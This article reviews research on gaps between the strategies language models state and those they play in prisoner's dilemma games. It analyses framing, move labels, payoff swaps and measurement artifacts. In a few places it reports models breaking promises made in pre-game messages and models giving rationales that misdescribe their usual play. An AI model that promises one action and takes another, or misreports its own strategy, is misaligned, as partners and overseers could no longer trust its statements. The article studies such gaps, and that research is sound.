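# How labels, cover stories and question formats create gaps between the strategies language models state and the ones they play

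## Stated strategies, played strategies and the wording around a game

Companies now build large language models into agents that negotiate, trade and coordinate on people's behalf. To study how these agents treat a partner, researchers use small games from economics. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and taking advantage of the other. A researcher can ask a model how it would play or have it play the game. The *stated strategy* is what the model says it would do, the *played strategy* is the rule that best describes its moves, and the *say-do gap* is the measured difference between them.

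In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with moves called "Option J" and "Option F". The prompt listed the points for each combination of moves but never used the words "prisoner" or "cooperate". After its partner picked F, the uncooperative move, once and then returned to J for good, GPT-4 picked F for the rest of the game. Nobody had asked GPT-4 beforehand for its strategy, but if a model had said it would reciprocate, by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move, playing this way would contradict its answer.

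Both the wording and the answer format changed between the question and the game, so the mismatch doesn't establish that such a model fails to do what it says. The question named a famous dilemma that the game prompt left unnamed. The model then described its strategy in ordinary words but made each move with a single letter. Either change might have altered the behaviour by itself.

Two exchanges show how much the names of the options alone can matter. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, had two instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 exchange messages before choosing between Option A, which was defection, and Option B, which was cooperation. In one trial, the first instance proposed that both play B, while its partner proposed that both play A. The first then played A and the partner played B, so each made the move the other had asked for. In another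 trial, the model suggested that both "cooperate with OptionA" and then played A, which kept its promise if judged by the letter but broke it if judged by the word "cooperate". The researchers chose these trials as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mismatches happen.

### The game and its payoffs

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) takes as its standard a version of the game in which two players choose at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

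Defection dominates in a single round. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a player who cares only about points should defect whatever the other does. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would do better by cooperating, which earns them 3 points each instead of 1. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than mutual cooperation.

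Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. Continuing to cooperate earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting now earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the temptation to defect (here 5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P the punishment for mutual defection (1). Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

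The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Defection is then the best move in the final round, so cooperating in the round before it cannot secure later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the invented case, the prompt from Akata and colleagues sets the length at ten rounds. If the question about "a repeated prisoner's dilemma" left the length open, the model described its play in one game and then played another, with different rules as well as different wording.

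### Five strategies and a notation

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that turns the history so far into a next move. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) lists the strategies that recur in studies of human players, of which this section needs five. Two of these, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0.

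All five can be written as *memory-one strategies*, rules that depend only on the previous round. Each consists of five probabilities of cooperating, (p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first applies to the opening round, and the others apply after each possible outcome of the previous round. The player's own move is written first, so pCD is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

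| Strategy | Opening round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for grim trigger assumes that the player never defects by accident. Real players, models included, often land between 0 and 1.

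The notation also shows differences between strategies that a *cooperation rate* misses. This rate is the share of moves that are the cooperative action, whatever its label. Playing tit-for-tat against a partner who alternates and tossing a coin can both produce a rate of one half.

### Getting a model to state its strategy

Researchers elicit stated strategies in several ways, some closer to the game than others. The most distant is the attitude item, a question about a value or trait that doesn't mention a game, such as how strongly the model agrees that one should return a favour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it expresses in response to abstract or general prompts.

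A free description, in which the model explains in its own words how it plays or would play, is closer. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) contains one that Google's Gemini wrote to justify a move. Gemini named tit-for-tat, praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, and settled on cooperation. But it mistakenly inferred from a 75% chance of ending after each round that the match would last about four rounds, when the true average is one and a third. The chance of another round was 25%, half of what cooperation needs at these payoffs. Gemini defected in almost all other cases, so this rationale, though well argued, is a quite misleading account of how it usually played.

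A declaration before play commits the model to something more definite. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each model write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. Comparing the three steps shows whether a model that departed from its announcement had planned to or changed course at the last moment. The researchers rightly warn that the plan is itself generated text and need not reflect the computation that produces the move. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models declare their strategies as Python code that then plays the game, so the stated strategy is the one played.

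A model can also state its strategy in a message to its opponent. Anwar and Georgalos pair people with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and allow chat either before the first round of a game or before every round. Chatting before every round lets the players revise what they agreed. Because a message may change the opponent's behaviour, a model that promises cooperation and then defects may be bluffing rather than mistaken about its own strategy.

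### Reading a strategy off the moves

Researchers have to infer a played strategy from the player's moves. Fontana and colleagues, like Anwar and Georgalos, use the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which starts from a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that a player following a given strategy makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and the other move, by mistake, with probability γ. If m of n moves match the strategy, the probability of the whole sequence is (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

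If nine of ten moves fit tit-for-tat, five fit always cooperate, and γ is 0.1, the sequence has a probability of about 0.039 under tit-for-tat and about 0.000006 under always cooperate, a ratio of more than 6,000 to one. Given many sequences, the method searches for the mixture of strategies and the rate of slips that make the whole set most probable. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a trained classifier for the same purpose, identifying the standard strategies that best explain a record of play.

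Pal and colleagues run some ten-round games between models, but they infer each model's memory-one strategy without a played game, by asking for its move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. They ask 50 times per situation and use the share of cooperative answers as the model's probability of cooperating there. A model that cooperates 13 times out of 50 after being exploited gets pCD = 0.26. This method covers all five situations, while ordinary play often misses some. But it is only partly like play, because the model picks a move in response to a history that the researchers wrote.

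Ordinary play has the opposite weakness, because it only reaches some of the slots. Against a partner who always cooperates, four of the five strategies in the table produce the same moves. Anwar and Georgalos encountered this problem with GPT-5.2. The estimated share of tit-for-tat in its play ranged from 47% to 90% across their treatments, and they attributed the variation to the histories it encountered, since the model itself had not changed. So a model could describe tit-for-tat, follow it among cooperators, and still be classified as an unconditional cooperator, which would look like a say-do gap even though the model had played the strategy it stated.

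### Frames, labels, stories and interfaces

The *frame* is everything in a prompt that can change without changing the payoffs or the rules, including the order of the options and the name of the game. One prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) is titled "Prisoner's Dilemma" and includes a description of a classic social dilemma, a note that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 under the moves Cooperate and Defect. Without the title and the commentary, the prompt would present the same game in a different frame.

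A *move label* is the word, letter or symbol that names an action. The same work uses Circle and Square for other games. With those labels and the present payoffs, a prompt would read: "If both choose Circle, each gets 3 points; if you choose Square and the other chooses Circle, you get 5 and the other gets 0." Pal and colleagues use L for cooperation and R for defection. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses blue and yellow, and never names the game in the prompt, so that the models will not recognise it.

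The *cover story* is the situation used to present the payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) sets its games in contexts with names such as "biz" and "friendsharing". A business story for the payoffs above could have two shops deciding whether to hold their prices or undercut each other. If both hold, each earns 3,000; if only one undercuts, it earns 5,000 and its rival earns nothing; if both undercut, each earns 1,000.

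The *interface* is the format used to get an answer from the model. In a questionnaire, the model might rate from 1 to 7 how likely it is to pass up 5 points so that both players can have 3. In a single question about a given history, the model might read that it chose J last round and got 0 points while the other player chose F and got 5, and then choose its next move. In a full game, the model plays many rounds, and its own earlier moves become part of its input.

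Sampling temperature and step-by-step reasoning also vary with the interface. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. At zero, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to zero and allow one token, whereas Fontana and colleagues set it to 0.7 and repeat every game 100 times. At 0.7, a single move that contradicts a stated strategy proves very little. A model also has room to reason when it describes its strategy freely, but not when it answers with a one-letter move, so comparing the two may measure the effect of reasoning.

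### Two readings of the gap

One interpretation is that the say-do gap is a stable inconsistency between a model's descriptions and its moves, which persists however the game is worded. *Alignment Revisited* takes its terms from economics, where researchers have long known that people report preferences closer to ideals and socially desirable answers, while their choices depend on circumstances. If models are similar, interviewing an agent is a poor way to predict its behaviour, even when the questions are carefully worded.

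The other reading is that the gap arises because the model states its strategy in one context and plays in another. The model may respond consistently to each prompt, but the prompts differ. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes this approach to stated and revealed preferences by varying how the researcher asks. One of its protocols adds "Equal" and "Depends" to a choice between two actions, and only answers that pick one of the actions count towards the model's ranking of values.

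The two readings predict different sizes for the *matched gap*, the say-do gap measured with the same frame for the stated and the played strategy. If the model itself is inconsistent, most of the gap should remain when the frames match. If the change of context causes the inconsistency, most of the gap should disappear, and changing the frame alone should change the stated or the played strategy by a comparable amount, which is called a *frame shift*.

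## Separating a change of wording from a real inconsistency

Testing these predictions requires measuring both the stated and the played strategy in more than one frame. Let s(f) be the cooperation rate that a model states under frame f, for instance the share of runs in which it answers that it would cooperate. Let p(f) be the rate at which it cooperates when it plays under f. If a study asks about cooperating and defecting (frame a) but labels the moves with letters in the game (frame b), it measures s(a) − p(b), a crossed gap that mixes the effect of the wording with the difference between stating and playing.

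### Splitting the crossed gap

Adding and subtracting s(b) separates the two effects:

s(a) − p(b) = [s(a) − s(b)] + [s(b) − p(b)]

Here s(a) − s(b) is the frame shift in the stated strategy, and s(b) − p(b) is the matched gap under b. Adding and subtracting p(a) instead gives

s(a) − p(b) = [s(a) − p(a)] + [p(a) − p(b)]

where s(a) − p(a) is the matched gap under a, and p(a) − p(b) is the frame shift in the played strategy. Both equations are exact, but they can attribute different amounts to the wording.

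Suppose a hypothetical model states a cooperation rate of 0.90 and plays at 0.85 when the actions are labelled Cooperate and Defect, but states 0.60 and plays at 0.50 when they are labelled with letters. A study that uses the word labels when asking for the model's strategy and the letters when it plays would find a crossed gap of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. By the first equation, this is a frame shift of 0.30 plus a matched gap of 0.10. By the second, the frame shift is 0.35 and the matched gap is 0.05. Framing therefore accounts for 0.30 to 0.35 of the 0.40 gap, depending on which equation is used.

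The two splits differ because the letters lower the stated rate by 0.30 and the played rate by 0.35. The effect of the wording depends on whether the model is stating or playing, which statisticians call an interaction. If the letters lowered both rates equally, the matched gaps would be equal, and so would the splits.

Demographers have long faced the same ambiguity. In the 1950s the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa worked out how to split, for example, the difference between two groups' death rates into a part due to their different age structures and a part due to different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe two versions of her method. One averages over the two groups, so that neither serves as the reference, and the other reports the interaction as a third component. Averaging in the same way here would attribute 0.325 to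 the wording and 0.075 to the matched gap. These figures are simpler to report than a range, but they hide the fact that the wording had different effects on statement and play.

A study needs to measure all four cells, the stated and the played rate in each frame, because very different models can have the same rates in two of them. The three invented models below all state 0.90 in words and play at 0.50 in letters, so a crossed study would report a gap of 0.40 for each. Model 1 is the one just described.

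| Invented model | Stated, words | Played, words | Stated, letters | Played, letters | Matched gap, words | Matched gap, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The labels don't affect Model 2, which overstates its cooperation by 0.40 in both frames. This is the stable inconsistency expected under the first reading of the gap. Model 3 overstates its cooperation by 0.20 when the moves have names and understates it by 0.20 when they have letters, so its matched gaps average zero. The share of its crossed gap that comes from framing is not meaningful, because it is 150% by one split and 50% by the other. Reports should therefore give the matched gap for each frame, with its sign.

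Even the direction of a crossed gap can depend on which wording was used for the question and which for the game. If the study had asked Model 1 in letters and let it play in words, the gap would have been 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25, and the model would have seemed more cooperative in its actions than in its answers.

### From rates to strategies

The same arithmetic works for memory-one strategies. The researcher splits the gap in each of the five probabilities separately.

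Comparing stated and played moves in each situation is stricter than comparing cooperation rates, because differences can cancel out in a rate. Suppose a model states tit-for-tat but plays win-stay lose-shift against a partner who tosses a coin each round to choose a move. After the first round, both strategies cooperate half the time on average, so the rates agree. But after the model defects and its partner cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates and win-stay lose-shift defects. After both defect, tit-for-tat defects and win-stay lose-shift cooperates. There are five situations, the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and the model always contradicts its statement in two of them.

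A cooperation rate can also exaggerate a difference in strategy. Two players who both follow tit-for-tat for ten rounds cooperate throughout. If a new label makes one of them defect in the opening round and changes nothing else, that player copies its partner's cooperation in round two while the partner copies the defection, and the two alternate until the end. The player's cooperation rate falls from 100% to 50%, although only one of its five probabilities has changed. Most of the drop comes from later rounds, where the player follows the same rules but responds to different moves.

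Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, however, leave three of the five gaps unmeasured. One of these is the gap after the player has defected and the partner has cooperated, the only situation in which tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ. A model that states tit-for-tat but would keep defecting after any defection therefore matches its statement in all ten moves. This score overstates the model's consistency because the game never tested the false part of its statement.

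People who read records of play may not notice that several strategies fit the same moves. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* had people reconstruct strategies from histories of the prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted the moves equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. An analyst with the same tendency would conclude that a model was playing tit-for-tat, which punishes defection, from moves that an unconditional cooperator would also have made.

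The remedy is an opponent whose moves create the missing histories. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used thirteen scripted opponents in its cooperation games, so that every model faced the same rules of play. One of them, suspicious tit-for-tat, plays like tit-for-tat except that it defects in the first round. Against it, both tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate first and defect second. The opponent cooperates in round two, so in round three tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. An opponent that always defects could not separate them, because both would defect from the second round on. But it would show what the model does after mutual defection, which never occurs when suspicious tit-for-tat plays against tit-for-tat.

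### The noise floor

Even a model whose statements match its play perfectly will show some gap in a finite sample. A cooperation rate r estimated from n independent runs has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), which is about 0.11 for 20 runs and a rate of 0.5. A gap is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.16. Even if the true gap were zero, the measured gap would average about 0.13 in absolute size. A study that averages the absolute sizes of many gaps will therefore always find an inconsistency, even if none exists.

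With 20 runs per cell, both matched gaps of Model 1 would be smaller than their standard errors, while both frame shifts would be more than two standard errors from zero. That would be enough data to show that the wording matters, but not that the remaining gap is real. Reducing the standard error of a gap to 0.05 takes about 200 runs per cell when the rates are near one half.

The runs have to be independent, and rounds of the same game are not. If a model either cooperates for all ten rounds of a game or defects for all ten, 20 games produce 200 moves but only 20 independent observations. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore play every condition 30 times and count each run once.

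Asking a model for its strategy at one temperature and having it play at another can create a gap even when its preferences are identical, and more runs won't remove it. Suppose that a model's answer is a single token and that it picks the cooperative one with probability 0.60 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probability rises to about 0.69, and at zero the model picks it practically every time. Temperature zero also magnifies small shifts, because a change of wording that moves the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 turns constant cooperation into constant defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, sample at temperature 1 to avoid suppressing mixed strategies, in which a player randomises between moves. They warn that their estimates of how sharply a model responds to payoffs still reflect both its preferences and the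 effects of sampling.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how the model would respond to another prompt with the same meaning. Ye and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and changed only the layout of this description. When two copies played each other for ten rounds, those given the description as a bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given it as plain prose. Against a partner that always cooperated, copies given a table earned 2 points a round more than copies given prose, which is the difference between defecting every time, for 5 points, and cooperating every time, for 3.

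The same change of layout produced a gap of about 77 points in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek's V3.2. Researchers also can't avoid the problem by choosing a reliable family of models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models from six families on pairs of prompt templates with the same meaning and found that no family was consistently the most stable.

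To attribute a frame shift to move labels, a researcher needs several rewordings of each frame that keep its meaning and its labels, and the shift between labels has to exceed the spread among the rewordings. If the layout had changed along with the labels, a drop of 0.30 like Model 1's would be weak evidence of a label effect in GPT-5.2, but it would be hard to attribute to the layout in DeepSeek's V3.2.

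### Two senses of "artifact"

Researchers often call a result an artifact if it depends on the prompt. The word can mean an accident of one test that disappears when the test is fixed, or a reproducible dependence on wording that would also appear when people use the model.

Many apparent inconsistencies come from the way answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. It traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording to rigid answer matching and similar scoring methods, which marked correct answers wrong when they were phrased unusually. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the scores varied much less between templates. In a game where J is the first option, a scoring program that looks for the letter J might reject "I'll go with the first option".

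Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a more drastic case when they audited their own data. Their software recorded an empty answer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a defection. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used its entire limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. If Kimi had said it would always cooperate, these empty answers alone would have made it appear to break its word in 78% of rounds. Across all seven models, cooperation seemed to decline to 0.76 as the games went on, but it stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 when only real answers were counted.

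The same audit found that wording had a real effect in another of the games. In this game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and risks a penalty if the opponent challenges a bluff. The researchers described the game in three ways: as a narrative, in formal language and as a bare list of payoffs. They first reported that both rewordings eliminated bluffing, but the log for the reworded prompts had omitted the history of play, and the analysis had counted the missing data as zeros.

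The corrected rates, for numbers of 3 or lower, show the opposite for one model and no effect for the other:

| Model | Narrative | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini's shift of nearly 60 points is more than ten times its standard error. That calculation treats the moves within a game as independent, but the margin is wide enough that chance would be an unlikely explanation even if the moves were considerably dependent. It is unclear which part of the wording caused the shift. Only the narrative version used the word "bluff", with a worked example, and only the other two versions showed the permitted claims again each round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that separating these causes would take a factorial design, which varies each feature independently, and that they have not run one. OpenAI has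 retired GPT-4o-mini, so anyone who runs that experiment now will have to use a different model.

A company that interviews an agent in one wording and deploys it in another faces the full crossed gap whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent resembles Model 1 and will work with letters, asking in letters cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.10. If it resembles Model 2, no rewording of the question will help, and the company has to watch it play to learn its strategy.

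### Whether any wording is neutral

One could object that every prompt has to call the moves something, and that letters are no more neutral than words. If the model's choices change with each wording, perhaps it has no underlying strategy that its statements could describe correctly or incorrectly.

*Mind the Gap*, which compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the ones they favour in concrete dilemmas, gives the objection some support. When the models could answer "Equal" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, so much of their decisiveness in ordinary tests comes from being forced to choose. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, offering these options only in the abstract questions raised the rank correlation between stated and revealed values from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted. Matching the formats by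 offering the options in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

But how a model plays under a given wording is itself a disposition, and a statement made under that wording can describe it well or badly. The four-cell design therefore doesn't need to assume a disposition independent of framing. Model 1 has no single cooperation rate, yet its statements come within 0.10 of its play in both frames. The objection does rule out treating a model's say-do gap as one number. An average over frames needs weights, and the sensible weights are how often each wording will occur in use. Even under the same wording, the conditions for stating and playing a strategy won't match completely, because answering a question is never quite the same as playing a round.

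Ye and colleagues consider a related objection, that all empirical methods are sensitive to arbitrary choices. They agree, but reply that other fields have routines for handling this, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. For simulations with language models, they propose sorting changes to the setup by whether they matter to the claim being tested. If a result varies with relevant conditions, it holds only under some of them, whereas if it varies with irrelevant details, it depends on how the simulation was implemented.

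A model has no good reason to play a prisoner's dilemma differently when the prompt uses bullet points instead of prose, but move labels are harder to classify. The payoffs are the same whether a move is called Defect or F, so a player who cares only about points should ignore the name. But "Defect" also suggests how other people would judge the move, and a player who cares about that has a reason to respond to it. A model that plays differently when moves are named with words instead of letters may therefore be responding reasonably to what the words mean.

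## Renaming and swapping the moves

People also respond to the names of the moves. Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007), in *Speaking the Same Language*, compared a prisoner's dilemma without labels to versions that used researchers' own labels for the game, the choices and the outcomes. People cooperated significantly more with the labels, and words such as "trust" and "cooperate/defect" raised cooperation further. Experimenters had mostly kept such words out of the game but still described the choices as cooperative or competitive, so they may have been studying a different game from the one their participants thought they were playing.

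*Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) reports that most of the participants said they had paid no attention to the labels. In their own experiments, Mieth and colleagues named the moves "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players and "A" and "B" for others. Players met a new partner, simulated by a computer program, in every round and could pay to punish that partner afterwards. The moral labels made players punish defectors more often in both experiments, but they raised cooperation only in the second, where partners punished the players for defecting. So a label can affect cooperation through what a player expects from others. Labels can also reduce cooperation. Mieth and colleagues describe an early study in which people cooperated less when the moves were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when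 they had letters, perhaps because the words made the payoffs easier to understand.

Labelling the moves with letters doesn't remove the frame either. In *What does "clean" really mean?*, Engel and Rand (2014) had 809 Americans play a single round online. The round was described in neutral language, as a team's joint effort, as joint protection against losses, or as price competition in a market. In one version, mutual cooperation paid 20 cents each and defecting against a cooperator paid 28. The regression estimates correspond to cooperation rates of 74% with neutral language, 73% in the team and 57% in the market. When defection paid better, the rates were 54%, 48% and 39%, in the same order. Engel and Rand conclude that people who get no story supply a cooperative one themselves. A language model may do the same when its moves are labelled with letters.

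### Two tests

Two changes to a prompt can separate the effect of a move's name from the effect of its payoffs. *Renaming* keeps the payoffs and replaces the words, such as Cooperate and Defect with X and Y, or with Circle and Square. *Swapping* keeps the words and exchanges their payoffs, so that "defect" becomes the move that helps the partner. Mathematically, a swap is also a renaming, because the game stays the same and only the names trade places. But swapped names give a misleading hint about what to do, whereas names like X and Y just remove the hint.

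A model that responds only to the payoffs and cooperates in 90% of runs will still do so after the moves are renamed or their names are swapped. After a swap, "defect" is the name of the cooperative move, so the model will pick that word in 90% of runs, up from 10%. A model that responds only to the words will keep picking "cooperate" in 90% of runs after a swap, so its true cooperation rate will fall to 10%. If X and Y replace the words, the names no longer guide this second model, and its choice will depend on habits such as preferring the first option.

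A model that chooses moves by their names and one that chooses by their payoffs behave identically in the usual version of the game, because the names and payoffs favour the same move. More runs of that version won't tell the two models apart.

### The prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs exchanged

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, used both tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral. The two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. The prompt described a repeated game, but Ong counted only the first-round choice. Each condition had 20 runs, and the models were tested with and without a request to reason first.

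One version of the prompt called the game an "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma". An intermediate version called it "a game" but kept everything else, including the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A neutral version called the moves X and Y. Ong ran each version with both standard and swapped payoffs.

Ong reports how often the models chose the word "defect", or Y in the neutral version. When the prompt named the game, both models' rates were 0.00 before and after the swap, with or without reasoning. With X and Y, GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.05 to 1.00 when it reasoned first. Because the swap makes "defect" and Y the cooperative moves, the table below gives all the figures as cooperation rates based on the payoffs.

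| Model | Named, standard | Named, swapped | Unnamed, standard | Unnamed, swapped | X and Y, standard | X and Y, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

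After the swap, "cooperate" is the dominant move in a single round, so choosing it isn't a mistake in itself. But a player who chose it for that reason would have chosen "defect" before the swap, and neither model ever did. In the excerpts of their reasoning that Ong prints, both models recalled tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and neither adjusted it to the new sentences. However, 20 runs without a single "defect" are still compatible with a true defection rate of up to about 14%.

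Removing the game's name, a one-sentence change to the prompt, led GPT-4o to choose "defect" in 14 of 20 swapped runs when it answered directly, but in only 7 when it reasoned first. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's presumptions. The difference between the two counts is a little over two standard errors, so this explanation is plausible but rests on few runs.

Ong's explanation for GPT-4o's choices is less convincing. In the excerpt, the model identified the prisoner's dilemma without being given the name. It stated the sentences for matching moves correctly, but for mismatched moves it gave those of the standard game, in which the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years. Ong argues that this error made it choose "cooperate", but under the misread payoffs "defect" is better whatever the partner does. Defecting brings no sentence instead of three years if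 the partner cooperates, and one year instead of five if the partner defects. Mutual defection is also better for both players than mutual cooperation. The error shows that memorised payoffs influenced the model's reasoning, but a model that acted on them would have defected. A memorised rule, such as starting with cooperation, explains the choice better.

With the labels X and Y, swapping the payoffs changed none of the four rates by more than sampling error. Reasoning now raised GPT-4o's cooperation from about three quarters of runs to nearly all of them. In the swapped game, the model identified Y as cooperation, although the prompt never used the word. Mistral-Nemo wrote in one excerpt that it was best to play randomly to avoid predictable patterns, but its moves were quite predictable. With reasoning, it cooperated in 89% of runs before the swap and 75% after. If its other runs contained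 similar reasoning, this would be a say-do gap within a single prompt.

Besides renaming the moves, the neutral version turned prison years into losses in dollars, prisoners into players, and the "game" into a "competition". Within each version, Ong compared swapped and standard payoffs in otherwise identical wording, so each swap is a clean test. But comparing the named and neutral versions can't show whether the models followed the payoffs because of the letters or because the prison was removed. A version that kept the prisoners and prison years but called the moves X and Y would settle this. Both models date from 2024, and Ong tested no later models trained to reason at length.

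The columns with standard payoffs matter most for the say-do gap because most studies use them. Going from the named game to X and Y lowered cooperation by 0.05 and 0.25 in GPT-4o, and by 0.11 and 0 in Mistral-Nemo. These frame shifts are far smaller than the drop from 1.00 to 0.00 that the swap caused. A model can depend almost entirely on the words and still play almost the same way without them, as long as something else leads it to the same move.

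### Stag and Hare in repeated games

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, renamed the moves Stag and Hare in games of 16 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points, mutual defection gave each 2, and a lone defector got 6 while the cooperator got 1. The names come from a different well-known game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. They are not neutral, because a model that knows the stag hunt could infer that Stag is the cooperative move.

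The researchers also kept the names Cooperate and Defect but gave them stag hunt payoffs, where mutual cooperation pays 6 and a lone defector gets 4. The last version changed both the names and the payoffs. They ran each version five times per pairing, or twice when the model chose each move by a majority vote among several sampled answers. The opponents were other instances of the same model and four simple programs. Besides points and cooperation rates, they measured "opponent comprehension", the first round from which a model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Two players who always make the same move as each other meet this standard from the start, so it measures whether a model avoids exploitation more than whether it understands its opponent.

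The captions of two sets of results appear to be swapped. In the set captioned as a change of labels only, many pairs cooperate in every round and earn 96 points each. That total matches the stag hunt's payoff of 6 points a round, whereas the original payoffs would give them only 4 a round, or 64 in total. In the set captioned as a change of both labels and payoffs, cooperating pairs earn 64 points each, which fits a change of labels only. The table below therefore uses this second set. It averages the published cooperation rates between instances of the same model over 18 combinations of prompting styles.

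| Model | Cooperate and Defect | Stag and Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Only Mistral Large changed much. Its cooperation rate fell in all 18 combinations, so the drop is unlikely to be chance even with so few games in each. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama evidently followed the course of the game, since both cooperated in only 10% to 20% of rounds against a program that always defected, under either pair of names. Their perfect scores are therefore unlikely to come from a habit of picking the first option, even though the prompts always listed the cooperative move first.

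The captions also affect Georgousis and colleagues' conclusion that new names can greatly delay a model's recognition of a simple opponent, to round 14 or later even for strong models. But in the results that fit a change of labels, Claude Sonnet 3.5 needs about two rounds to recognize the program that always defects, as it does with the original names.

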